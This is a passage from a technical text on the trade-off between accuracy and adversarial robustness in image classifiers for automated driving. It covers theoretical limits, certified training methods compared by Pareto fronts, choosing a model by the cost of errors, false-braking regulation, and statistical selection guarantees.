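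With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can reach at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean inputs and under attack.

The result depends on three assumptions. The strong feature must be imperfect, because with $p=1$ it would give 100% on both measures. The attack must be large enough to reverse the weak features. The two classes must overlap, so that the same input can occur with either label. More data cannot help, because no classifier for this task is both very accurate and robust.

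*Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) also finds a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, even with unlimited data and computing power. It covers linear regression, a two-class problem with normally distributed features, and a simple model of neural networks. In linear regression, larger weights increase the damage from an attack, so the robust solution uses smaller weights than the ones that predict best. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar loss of accuracy for a simplified transformer with infinite data, except in one special case. All these proofs concern simple models or artificial data, so they show that robustness can require a loss of accuracy but don't establish that it does for camera images.

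### A limit for every image classifier

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that holds for any classifier, including a person sorting images by eye. They treat every possible image as a point and link two points if the images differ in a single colour value. Any class containing at most half of all possible images has so many links to images outside it that most of its images lie near its edge. A small change is therefore enough to move most images in such a class into another class.

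For images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels and $b$ bits per value, at most a share $r$ of the class can withstand every change of Euclidean length

$$\sqrt{2\ln(2/r)}+\frac{2n\sqrt h}{2^b}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and $r=0.5$, this distance is 2.1, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses the common Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 0.14, which is fifteen times smaller. Even changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.74. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that withstands the perturbations researchers usually test. It also covers all possible images, nearly all of which look like random static, so it gives no figure for photographs.

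### Why an accurate and robust classifier should exist

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, the same measure that defines the $\varepsilon$-ball.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual $\varepsilon$ |
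|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Except for a few duplicate or very noisy images, images from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest member would therefore be both accurate and robust. In CIFAR-10, for example, a perturbed image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

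Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in such data. They point out that Tsipras and colleagues use overlapping classes and an attack that is large compared with the gap between the classes' means.

The proof assumes that the classifier knows every image that each class can contain. With a finite training set, a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat. So the proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it.

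The measured distances may also overstate how well separated the classes are for a detector. An image of a faint, distant pedestrian may be only 8/255 from an image of the same road without one, so the two images' perturbation sets overlap once $\varepsilon$ reaches 4/255. A driving dataset is unlikely to contain both images, so measuring distances within it would not reveal this overlap.

### Too little data

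Prach and Lampert show that learning a robust classifier can be infeasible even when a perfect one exists. In their construction, each input has $d-1$ strong features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign is the label. The strong features also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with $2^{d-1}$ entries. An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature and always be right, but an attack can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. When $d=27$, the table has about 67 million entries. A million training examples cover at most 1.5% of them, and the learner has to guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is below 51%.

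CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert split its images into 3,072 components, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The components after the first 512 hold only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them still reached about 85% accuracy. The first 16 hold 72% of the variation, but a network trained on them reached only 43% on test images. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 with components 513 to 3,072, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy only 35%. These results fit Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, that ordinary networks gain accuracy from features that predict the label but break under small perturbations.

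In Prach and Lampert's experiments, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy, while more computing time alone added much less.

Yang and colleagues found that after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 93.5% on the training images but 43.5% on the test images, a gap typical of too little data. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed such gaps. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack.

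Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took data much further. They trained a large WideResNet on 500 million samples, mostly from image generators, and reached 93.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.7% under AutoAttack. They also fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

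Here $L$ is the TRADES loss on test images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $B$ and $E$ also depend on the quality of the generated images. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy with the paper's methods would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the time. Progress since then has been slow, and the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard in July 2026 was 75.3%.

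One result from Tsipras and colleagues seems to contradict this. With few training images, adversarial training could give higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, most clearly on MNIST, but with the full datasets it gave lower clean accuracy. Ordinary networks also improve with more data, so adding data can raise a robust network's clean accuracy without closing the gap. On CIFAR-10, though, the remaining gap is only a few percentage points.

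### Capacity and optimisation

A network that is too small fails on its training images as well. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's view that insufficient network size is the real source of the trade-off, because a robust classifier has to be more complex than an accurate one. In Yang and colleagues' MNIST results, for example, a small network trained with a strong TRADES penalty ($\beta=6$) reached 97.5% clean accuracy on both training and test images, and 93.7% under attack. A larger network reached 99.6% clean accuracy and 98.7% under attack.

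Network capacity does not currently seem to be the main obstacle to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained Lipschitz-bounded networks that fitted the training set almost perfectly, with provable robustness, but did much worse on test images. One of their architectures reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss. They expect larger networks to become necessary once there is far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, for the same amount of training computation, a 79-million-parameter network trained on more images was about one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack than an earlier network with 267 million parameters.

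The near-perfect fit also suggests that the optimiser was not the problem there, although reaching that fit took up to 3,000 passes through the data. Optimisation matters more in certified training, where training with tight bounds can give worse results than training with loose ones, and a sudden jump to the full $\varepsilon$ can make training fail.

### Images that no longer match their label

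Part of the missing robust accuracy may be impossible to recover because the attack has changed what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 test images that fooled their best network after AutoAttack altered them at $\varepsilon=8/255$. They judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning that too few of the four could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

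If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the limit from the scaling formula. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small, and its participants helped write the paper.

The distances in Yang and colleagues' table do not rule this out. Their nearest-member classifier would still label an attacked image of a cat "cat", even if people now saw a dog. Requiring the old label in such cases demands too much invariance, and training with that requirement teaches the network to ignore differences that matter.

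### Combining an accurate and a robust network

Some of the loss comes from making one network do both jobs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, instead run an ordinary classifier and a robust one side by side and mix their class probabilities:

$$(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{ordinary}}(x)+\alpha\,P_{\text{robust}}(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS assigns a probability of 1 to the class the ordinary network predicts. With two classes, the robust network's prediction then prevails only if the robust network gives it a probability more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ higher than the other class's, which is 0.67 for $\alpha=0.6$.

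Suppose the robust network misses a pedestrian in a clean image, giving "pedestrian" a probability of 0.4 and "no pedestrian" 0.6. The wrong answer leads by only 0.2, so the combined model keeps the ordinary network's correct answer. Now suppose an attack makes the ordinary network miss the pedestrian, while the robust network still gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9. The correct answer's lead of 0.8 is enough to override the ordinary network's mistake. If $\alpha$ were below 1/2, the required lead would be more than 1, the largest lead possible, so the robust network could never override the ordinary one.

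MixedNUTS also transforms the robust network's scores, using three adjustable parameters to widen the difference between confident and unconfident answers. Neither network needs retraining. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 7.9 points higher than that of the best single robust network, and its robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Bai and colleagues adapted their attacks to target the whole mixture, which a fair test requires. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, including mixtures, so a gain this large suggests that the single network was well short of any limit set by the data.

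The car has to run two networks on every image, but a proof of robustness may need to analyze only the robust one. If a verifier shows that the robust network's lead stays above $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ throughout the perturbation set, the ordinary network cannot change the mixture's answer there. *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (Anderson, 2024) proves guarantees for a related way of making an existing classifier robust. *Generalist++* (2025) trains a separate learner for each objective.

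### The extra cost of a proof

A network can be robust even though an affordable method cannot prove it. Suppose a network has to output a positive number near 0 and a negative one near −2 and 2. The function $f(x)=1-|x|$ does this, and a network can compute it as

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)$$

For $x$ between −0.75 and 0.75, the true output lies between 0.25 and 1. Interval analysis puts each relu term in [0, 0.75], subtracts both maxima and gets a range of [−0.5, 1]. The two terms can never be positive together, but interval analysis bounds each one separately. It therefore proves robustness only for radii below 0.5, although the network is robust for any radius below 1.

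*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that a different design cannot remove the problem completely. For any ReLU network that classifies three such points, whatever its size and shape, there is a true robustness statement that intervals cannot prove. The limit is stronger for networks with one hidden layer. If points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, intervals cannot prove any such network robust at radius $\alpha$ for $\lceil2/\alpha\rceil+5$ or more points, which is nine points at $\alpha=0.5$. Yet robust one-hidden-layer networks exist for any number of these points.

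These results only partly explain low certified accuracy, though Mirman and colleagues offer them as an explanation. The three-point theorem requires proofs for perturbation sets that grow until they touch, whereas $\varepsilon=0.031$ on CIFAR-10 is only about 30% of half the smallest distance between classes. Earlier theorems also show that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate other functions closely.

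The choice of bound matters too. For functions of one variable made of straight pieces, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that networks can represent any monotone function in a way that lets intervals give its exact range. Intervals cannot do this for every convex function, and $|x|$ is one where they fail. Methods that bound several neurons together can handle all such functions with a single layer.

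In practice, much of the loss from making robustness provable is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, the AD-CERT network's clean accuracy was 9.5 points below that of its adversarially trained teacher, while at most 3.3% of the images were robust but not proved to be.

### Finding the cause of a gap

A designer can often narrow down the cause by comparing results on training and test images.

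| Observation | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Robust on training images but not on test images | Too little data | Real or generated images, dropout, weight averaging |
| Weak on training images, better with a larger network | Too little capacity | A larger network |
| Weak on training images at any size, and results vary with the schedule | Optimisation | A slower increase in $\varepsilon$, longer training, a looser bound |
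| People also misread the attacked images | $\varepsilon$ too large | A smaller $\varepsilon$, or separate ranges for brightness and contrast |
| Attacks fail but the verifier cannot decide | Loose bounds | A tighter verifier, then certified training |

The attacked images are worth inspecting first, because this takes an afternoon and an excessive $\varepsilon$ makes all other results misleading. For a detector, the sample should include the smallest and faintest pedestrians that the requirements cover.

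A carmaker that lacks labelled data may still have plenty of unlabelled driving footage. An accurate ordinary network can label this footage, and the robust network can then train on it. Prach and Lampert describe this approach, and Wang and colleagues list it among the methods that improve the trade-off. The labels need checking for rare objects, since the robust network will learn the ordinary network's mistakes. A new training loss usually helps less. RPAT, for example, gained about a point.

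Another test can suggest whether the lost accuracy depended on fragile features, which a small perturbation can reverse. The designer removes the image components that vary least and trains an ordinary network on the rest. If this network's clean accuracy drops to about that of the robust network, the lost accuracy probably did depend on fragile features. In that case, more data may still reveal sturdier ones, as it has on CIFAR-10.

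If nothing in the table helps, the camera image may not contain enough reliable information at that $\varepsilon$. The remaining options are to add a sensor such as radar, accept errors on the safe side, or let the model abstain. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that abstaining can defeat some attacks that no classifier forced to answer can withstand.

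## Measuring the trade-off and choosing a model

The designer first has to find out which compromises between accuracy and caution different settings of a weight such as $\kappa$ or $\beta$ produce. The choice then depends on how much accuracy the application can give up, or on how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless stop.

### Why a single model says little

Papers on certified training usually report one model per method. For CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=2/255$, the original SABR paper reported 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, and the later MTL-IBP paper reported 80.1% and 63.2%. By those figures, MTL-IBP was better on both measures. But when Kaulen and colleagues tuned both methods in the same way, they found a SABR model with 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy, higher than both published models on both measures.

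Part of the original difference came from tuning. Some teams tune for certified accuracy alone, others tune for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most do not say what they tuned for. A single result therefore can't show whether a method is weak or was tuned for a different trade-off.

### How to trace a front

The simplest way to trace a front is to vary one trade-off parameter and train a network at each value, but this requires good values for all the other settings. Kaulen and colleagues instead search over all the settings together, because the best value of one often depends on the others. The settings include the learning rate, the optimiser, the lengths of the warm-up and the gradual increase in $\varepsilon$, and a factor that makes the training radius up to twice the test radius. Each method also has its own parameters, such as $\alpha$ for MTL-IBP or the relative box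 size for SABR, both between 0.001 and 0.5.

A full grid with even three values for each of ten settings would require 59,049 networks, which is far too many. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer. The program first trains networks with ten random combinations of settings, then fits a statistical model to each of the two accuracies. These models predict the result for any untried combination and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The program trains a network with the most promising combination, updates the predictions and repeats.

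"Promising" here means a large expected gain in hypervolume, the area of the chart that the front dominates. Suppose the front so far has one model with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy, and another with 70% and 64%. With accuracies written as fractions, the area is

$$0.80\times0.60+0.70\times(0.64-0.60)=0.508$$

A model with 78% and 63% would raise this to 0.510. A model with 75% and 59% would add nothing, because the first model dominates it. The program averages the gain over all the results the predictions allow, so it also tries settings whose results are still very uncertain.

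Kaulen and colleagues set minimum accuracies and gave no credit to models below them, which kept the search away from useless extremes. On CIFAR-10, the minimums were 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 40% clean and 25% certified at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they were 20% clean and 15% certified.

Measuring certified accuracy properly for every network would take too long, so the search estimates it with faster bounds. It tries IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and uses CROWN only on images that the other two cannot decide. These bounds underestimate certified accuracy, but the search only needs them to rank the networks. Among the networks that reached the fronts, the rank correlation between estimated and final certified accuracy averaged 0.76. It was 1.0 for IBP at 8/255 but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255.

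Fast bounds are also unsuitable for comparing methods. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for 2/255, CROWN certified 46.3% of images for SABR and 53.2% for IBP. Yet complete verification had certified 62.8% for the SABR configuration, while an attack showed that no verifier could certify more than 57.5% for the IBP network. Searching within each method separately avoids this error, although a search can still discard a network that only a slow verifier would have certified.

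Finally, a complete verifier checks the remaining models. If a front has more than five models, Kaulen and colleagues group those with nearly identical results and verify one from each group, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 227 hours and the verification of 11 networks took 1,585 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the verification to 227 hours and preserved the front. Shortening the search degraded the fronts more, since half the trials usually gave a good approximation but some fronts still improved noticeably in the last quarter of the search.

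### Certified training methods compared by their fronts

Kaulen and colleagues presented their comparison at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. For each method and benchmark, they ran three 100-trial searches, each with a different random seed, and merged the results. All the networks in the table have the same seven-layer architecture. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

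| Benchmark | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.3 / 54.3 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.5 / 54.1 | 77.7 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 83.1 / 60.0 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.5 / 62.8 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 79.1 / 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.2 / 28.3 | 56.9 / 32.8 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
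| | CROWN-IBP | 61.4 / 28.7 | 55.1 / 33.8 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
| | SABR | 59.1 / 28.7 | 58.1 / 31.6 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.8 / 32.6 | 55.0 / 34.7 | 51.9 / 35.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.2 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 31.9 / 21.8 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.4 / 20.7 | 31.2 / 21.0 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 42.3 / 23.1 | 42.1 / 27.4 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.8 / 30.5 | – | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At the two smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front. SABR is strongest where clean accuracy is high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is 1.8 points on TinyImageNet but only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which is less than the variation between training runs of the same configuration.

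At 8/255, all four methods contribute. IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two oldest, produce the models with the highest clean accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy but leads IBP by only 0.4 points. On MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP gave almost the same results, and Kaulen and colleagues suspect that interval-based training has reached its limit there.

Poor tuning had lowered the older methods' results the most. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained about five points of clean accuracy and six of certified accuracy over its original figures, reaching 76.8% and 59.9%, well ahead of IBP. Recent work had trained both CROWN-IBP and IBP without a clean loss once $\varepsilon$ began to rise, and restoring that loss was important. SABR and MTL-IBP often improved when the training or attack radius was larger than the test radius.

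Some of the best settings lie at the edge of the ranges searched. At 8/255, $\alpha$ and the SABR box size both reached their upper limit of 0.5, and on TinyImageNet both reached their lower limit of 0.001. A wider search might therefore find better models.

These fronts also weaken the case for AD-CERT, the 2026 distillation method. On TinyImageNet, the tuned SABR model beats AD-CERT on both clean accuracy (40.6% vs. 40.1%) and certified accuracy (28.9% vs. 28.2%). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT still leads by about 0.5 points in certified accuracy. A fair comparison would tune the distillation methods just as thoroughly.

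### Scores that tuning inflates

Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the test images, which they call a common but "clearly problematic" practice. To see how much this matters, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using 20% of the training images as a validation set, and used the test images only at the end. The fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated those tuned on the validation set for every method at 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255.

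Earlier published figures are therefore probably too high as well. However, if the networks in the validation experiment trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, they would have been somewhat weaker anyway, which may explain part of the gap.

Luck also affects which models reach a front, because the search trains each configuration only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen configurations with three seeds, some dominated others. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, so they disregarded smaller differences. A designer can do the same, and should retrain the final few candidates before choosing between them.

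### Choosing within an accuracy budget

One way to pick a point on the front is to set the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy for the application, then take the most robust model within that limit. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) applied this rule to networks that estimate where a camera is by finding the most similar photograph in a database of known places. Its measure was top-1 recall, the share of camera images whose best match comes from the right place. The starting points were two released networks, SuperVLAD and BoQ. An attack with $\varepsilon=1/255$ cut the recall of both to at most 0.2% on four test sets.

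Their baseline is ordinary adversarial training, adapted to rankings. It keeps the original loss on clean images and adds a loss when an attacked image $x'$ is not clearly closer to a photograph of the right place than to photographs of other places. The new method, ARAFT, uses a smoother version of that ranking loss and adds an anchor:

$$L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{rank}}\big(f_\theta(x')\big)+\big\|f_\theta(x')-f_0(x)\big\|^2$$

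The network's output $f_\theta(x')$ is a list of numbers that describes the attacked image $x'$, and $f_0$ is the released network, which stays fixed. The anchor pulls this output towards the released network's output for the clean image. This makes the new network more resistant to the attack and keeps it close to the released one.

Kira and colleagues set the budget at five points of clean recall before running any experiment. Every three epochs, they measured clean recall on 2,000 validation images and recall under ten-step attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. Robust recall in the table is the mean of the two recall figures under attack, and each entry is the best that any saved network reached within the budget.

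| Permitted loss of clean recall | SuperVLAD, ordinary | SuperVLAD, ARAFT | BoQ, ordinary | BoQ, ARAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | no trained model | 47.3% | no trained model | 55.3% |
| 10 points | 21.7% | 47.3% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| No limit | 56.1% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 55.3% |

Within the five-point budget, the only network available from ordinary adversarial training was the released one, which has no robustness. After three epochs, ordinary training had already lost 9.5 points of clean performance on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ. ARAFT lost 4.6 and 4.7 points at its most robust. Ordinary training became more robust than ARAFT only after losing 14.3 points on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ. A comparison of only the most robust network from each method would have favored ordinary training.

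More tuning might improve the baseline's front. Kira and colleagues tried two learning rates for it but kept the weight of the ranking loss at 1 and the training radius at 4/255. Lowering either might have produced a model within the budget. The anchor does seem to matter, since a version of ARAFT without it also had no model within five points.

The budget did not hold on new kinds of data. ARAFT lost 1.6 to 2.5 points of clean recall on one test set, 9.4 on another, and 17 to 24 on the two sets with strong changes of season or lighting. Fine-tuning accounts for part of this loss, because a copy of SuperVLAD fine-tuned without attacks also lost 6.5 points on one of those two sets. The validation images for a budget therefore have to come from the roads and seasons in which the car will drive.

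### Choosing by the cost of errors

A budget limits one loss but does not show whether the robustness gained is worth it. If the designer can compare the harm of the two errors, they can choose the model with the lowest expected harm. Suppose a car approaches an object 100,000 times, and 100 of those approaches involve a real hazard.

| Model | Hazards missed | False braking elsewhere | Number missed | Number of false brakings |
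|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.1% | 2 | about 100 |
| B | 1% | 0.5% | 1 | about 500 |

Choosing B prevents one miss and adds about 400 false brakings, so B is better only if a miss costs more than about 400 false brakings. In general, let $\pi$ be the share of approaches with a real hazard, $m$ a model's miss rate and $f$ its rate of false braking. B is better when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false braking}}\;>\;\frac{(1-\pi)(f_B-f_A)}{\pi\,(m_A-m_B)}=\frac{0.999\times0.004}{0.001\times0.01}\approx400$$

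The result depends heavily on $\pi$. If only 10 of the 100,000 approaches were real hazards, the break-even ratio would be about 4,000. Test data usually contain a far larger share of hazards than real driving. Pedestrians appear in 98% of the images in SMIRK's development data. At that share, B would look better even if one false braking were as bad as 120 misses. The designer should therefore measure $m$ and $f$ on test data but take $\pi$ from real driving.

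The counts in the example are also too small to trust. A model that really misses 2% of hazards has a 40% chance of missing at most one in a test of 100, so a test that size could not show that B misses fewer than A.

Railways are an extreme case because obstacles on the track are so rare. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, argues that false alarms there must be much less frequent than misses. Once a train begins emergency braking, it often cannot abort the braking before reaching a standstill, and the stop can damage the vehicle and block the line. He proposes plotting the distance at which a system detects a given share of obstacles against its false alarms per hour.

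An hourly rate is useful for cars too, because a rate per image can be deceptively low. SMIRK's limit of one false detection per thousand images would allow 36 false detections an hour if a detector ran on ten images a second. SMIRK avoids this by running its detector only when the radar detects an object less than four seconds away.

### When engineers suppress the alarm

Frequent false alarms can lead engineers to weaken the braking. In 2018 an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that, according to the preliminary investigation, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and relied on a human driver to intervene.

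According to the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Uber's software suppressed braking for one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. At 45 mph, the highest speed Uber allowed in these tests, a car covers 20 metres in that time. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that engineers had added the delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. When the delay began, the car could still have braked to reduce the impact, but the driver braked only after the collision.

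A delay like this changes the trade-off after training. The perception model's miss rate stays the same, but the car reacts too late to some hazards that the model has detected. The designer therefore has to count misses and false brakings for the whole system, with any such filter switched on.

### How US rules test for false braking

The US standard for emergency braking, which NHTSA amended in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (November 2024), includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives towards the steel road plate, which the eCFR text specifies as 2.4 metres by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, the car passes two vehicles standing outside its path, according to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a guide from the test equipment maker 4activeSystems. The 0.25 g limit on added braking applies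 in both tests.

These tests can reveal a system that mistakes metal plates or parked cars for obstacles, but they can't measure the rate of false braking. If model B's false brakings were no more likely in these scenes than elsewhere, it would have a 99% chance of passing one run of each. The carmaker has to estimate the rate from many hours of driving.

The standard also limits how far drivers can adjust the trade-off. With a few exceptions, such as police cars and towing, the manufacturer may not offer a control that puts the system into a mode that fails the requirements. A driver who dislikes false alarms therefore can't select a less sensitive setting if it would fail the collision tests.

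### Selecting a model with a statistical guarantee

Even with a sound rule, choosing the model with the best score among many can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a designer tests 50 models on the same 1,000 hazards, and each has a true miss rate just above the permitted 2%. Each model misses about 20 hazards on average. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring model will typically miss only about 11, so the designer will report a miss rate of 1.1%, but that model will miss about 2% of hazards in new data.

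Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, set out methods that avoid this. The designer fixes a limit $\alpha$ on the true error rate $R$ and a permitted probability $\delta$ of choosing wrongly. The selected model $\hat\lambda$ must then satisfy

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\big)\ge1-\delta$$

The guarantee doesn't say that the selected model is the best one, only that an unacceptable choice is rare.

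In learn-then-test, the method they build on, the designer starts by assuming that each candidate is unacceptable, then computes the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the candidate's true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. A small enough probability is evidence that the candidate is acceptable. The simplest correction for testing several candidates is to divide $\delta$ by their number. The table applies this to a limit of 2% on missed hazards, with 1,000 test hazards and $\delta=5\%$.

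| Number of candidates | Permitted error probability for each | Most misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 7 |

If the designer allowed each model 12 misses, the chance that at least one of the 50 unacceptable models passes would be about 85%. With the limit of seven, that chance is below 4%. In a similar example from Farzaneh and Simeone, 50 independent tests that each have a 1% chance of a false claim produce at least one false claim 39.5% of the time.

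Testing in a fixed order avoids dividing $\delta$. This suits a confidence threshold such as SMIRK's 0.448, because raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed pedestrians. The designer starts at the lowest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure, and chooses the last threshold that passed. The designer can select an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one tested passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

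An emergency brake needs limits on both misses and false alarms, so a candidate has to pass a test for each at the required level. Pareto testing, which Farzaneh and Simeone also describe, tests only candidates on the measured Pareto front, in a fixed order. The designer should find the front and the order on one set of data and run the tests on another. Otherwise, a candidate that looked good by chance in the first step would have the same advantage in the tests.

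Verifying a strict limit requires a lot of data. To show at the 5% level that a single model makes at most one false detection per thousand images, the designer needs about 3,000 independent images without any false detection. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so 3,000 frames from a few drives would not be enough.

Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *When Robustness Meets Conservativeness*, offer a simpler correction for drawing a whole front. For an error that counts as 0 or 1 and $n$ test cases with an average error of $\bar\ell$, the corrected estimate is

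$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar\ell+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 12 misses in 1,000 hazards, this gives 1.3% instead of 1.2%. Averaged over possible test sets, the estimate is at least the true rate, provided the setting was fixed in advance rather than chosen afterwards because it looked best. The estimate can still be too low on any particular test set, so this guarantee is weaker than the one from learn-then-test.

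These methods can cover perturbations as well as ordinary errors. The designer counts an error whenever a verifier cannot prove that the model answers correctly for every input in the perturbation set, and limits the rate of such failures. Counting only the errors found by a particular attack would take less computation, but the guarantee would then apply only to that attack. For the SABR networks at 2/255, verification averaged 52 seconds per image, or about 14 hours for 1,000 images.

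All these guarantees assume that the test data resemble what the car will meet, and they cover only one round of selection. If every candidate fails and the designer retrains and tests again on the same images, the old results will have influenced the new models. For the next round, the designer needs either new images or a share of $\delta$ and some unused images set aside from the start.

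## Checking the trained model for certification

Once the designer has chosen a model, an authority or an independent assessor will want evidence that it meets its requirements. Quick checks come first, so that the slow ones only have to deal with images that are still undecided:

1. Attack every test image. One harmful perturbation settles the question for that image, and a search often finds it within seconds.
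2. Compute fast but incomplete bounds, with a method such as IBP or CROWN, for the images that survive. If the right answer stays ahead even in the bounds' worst case, that image needs no further work.
3. Run a complete verifier on the rest, with a time limit. Given unlimited time, it would always end with a proof or a counterexample.
4. Use statistics to estimate how often the model fails where nobody has a proof.

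### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier searches the perturbation set for an input that breaks the required property. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for that image. Many tools print "UNSAT" in this case because their search problem has no solution. If the verifier finds such an input, it has refuted the property and prints "SAT". If it reaches the time limit first, the result is inconclusive.

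A refutation is easy to check, because it comes with a concrete image that anyone can feed to the network. The engineer should also look at that image, in case the perturbation set is so large that the pedestrian is no longer visible. A proof is harder to check, because it is only valid if the verifier has no bugs and the verifier's description of the network matches the software in the car.

### Branch and bound

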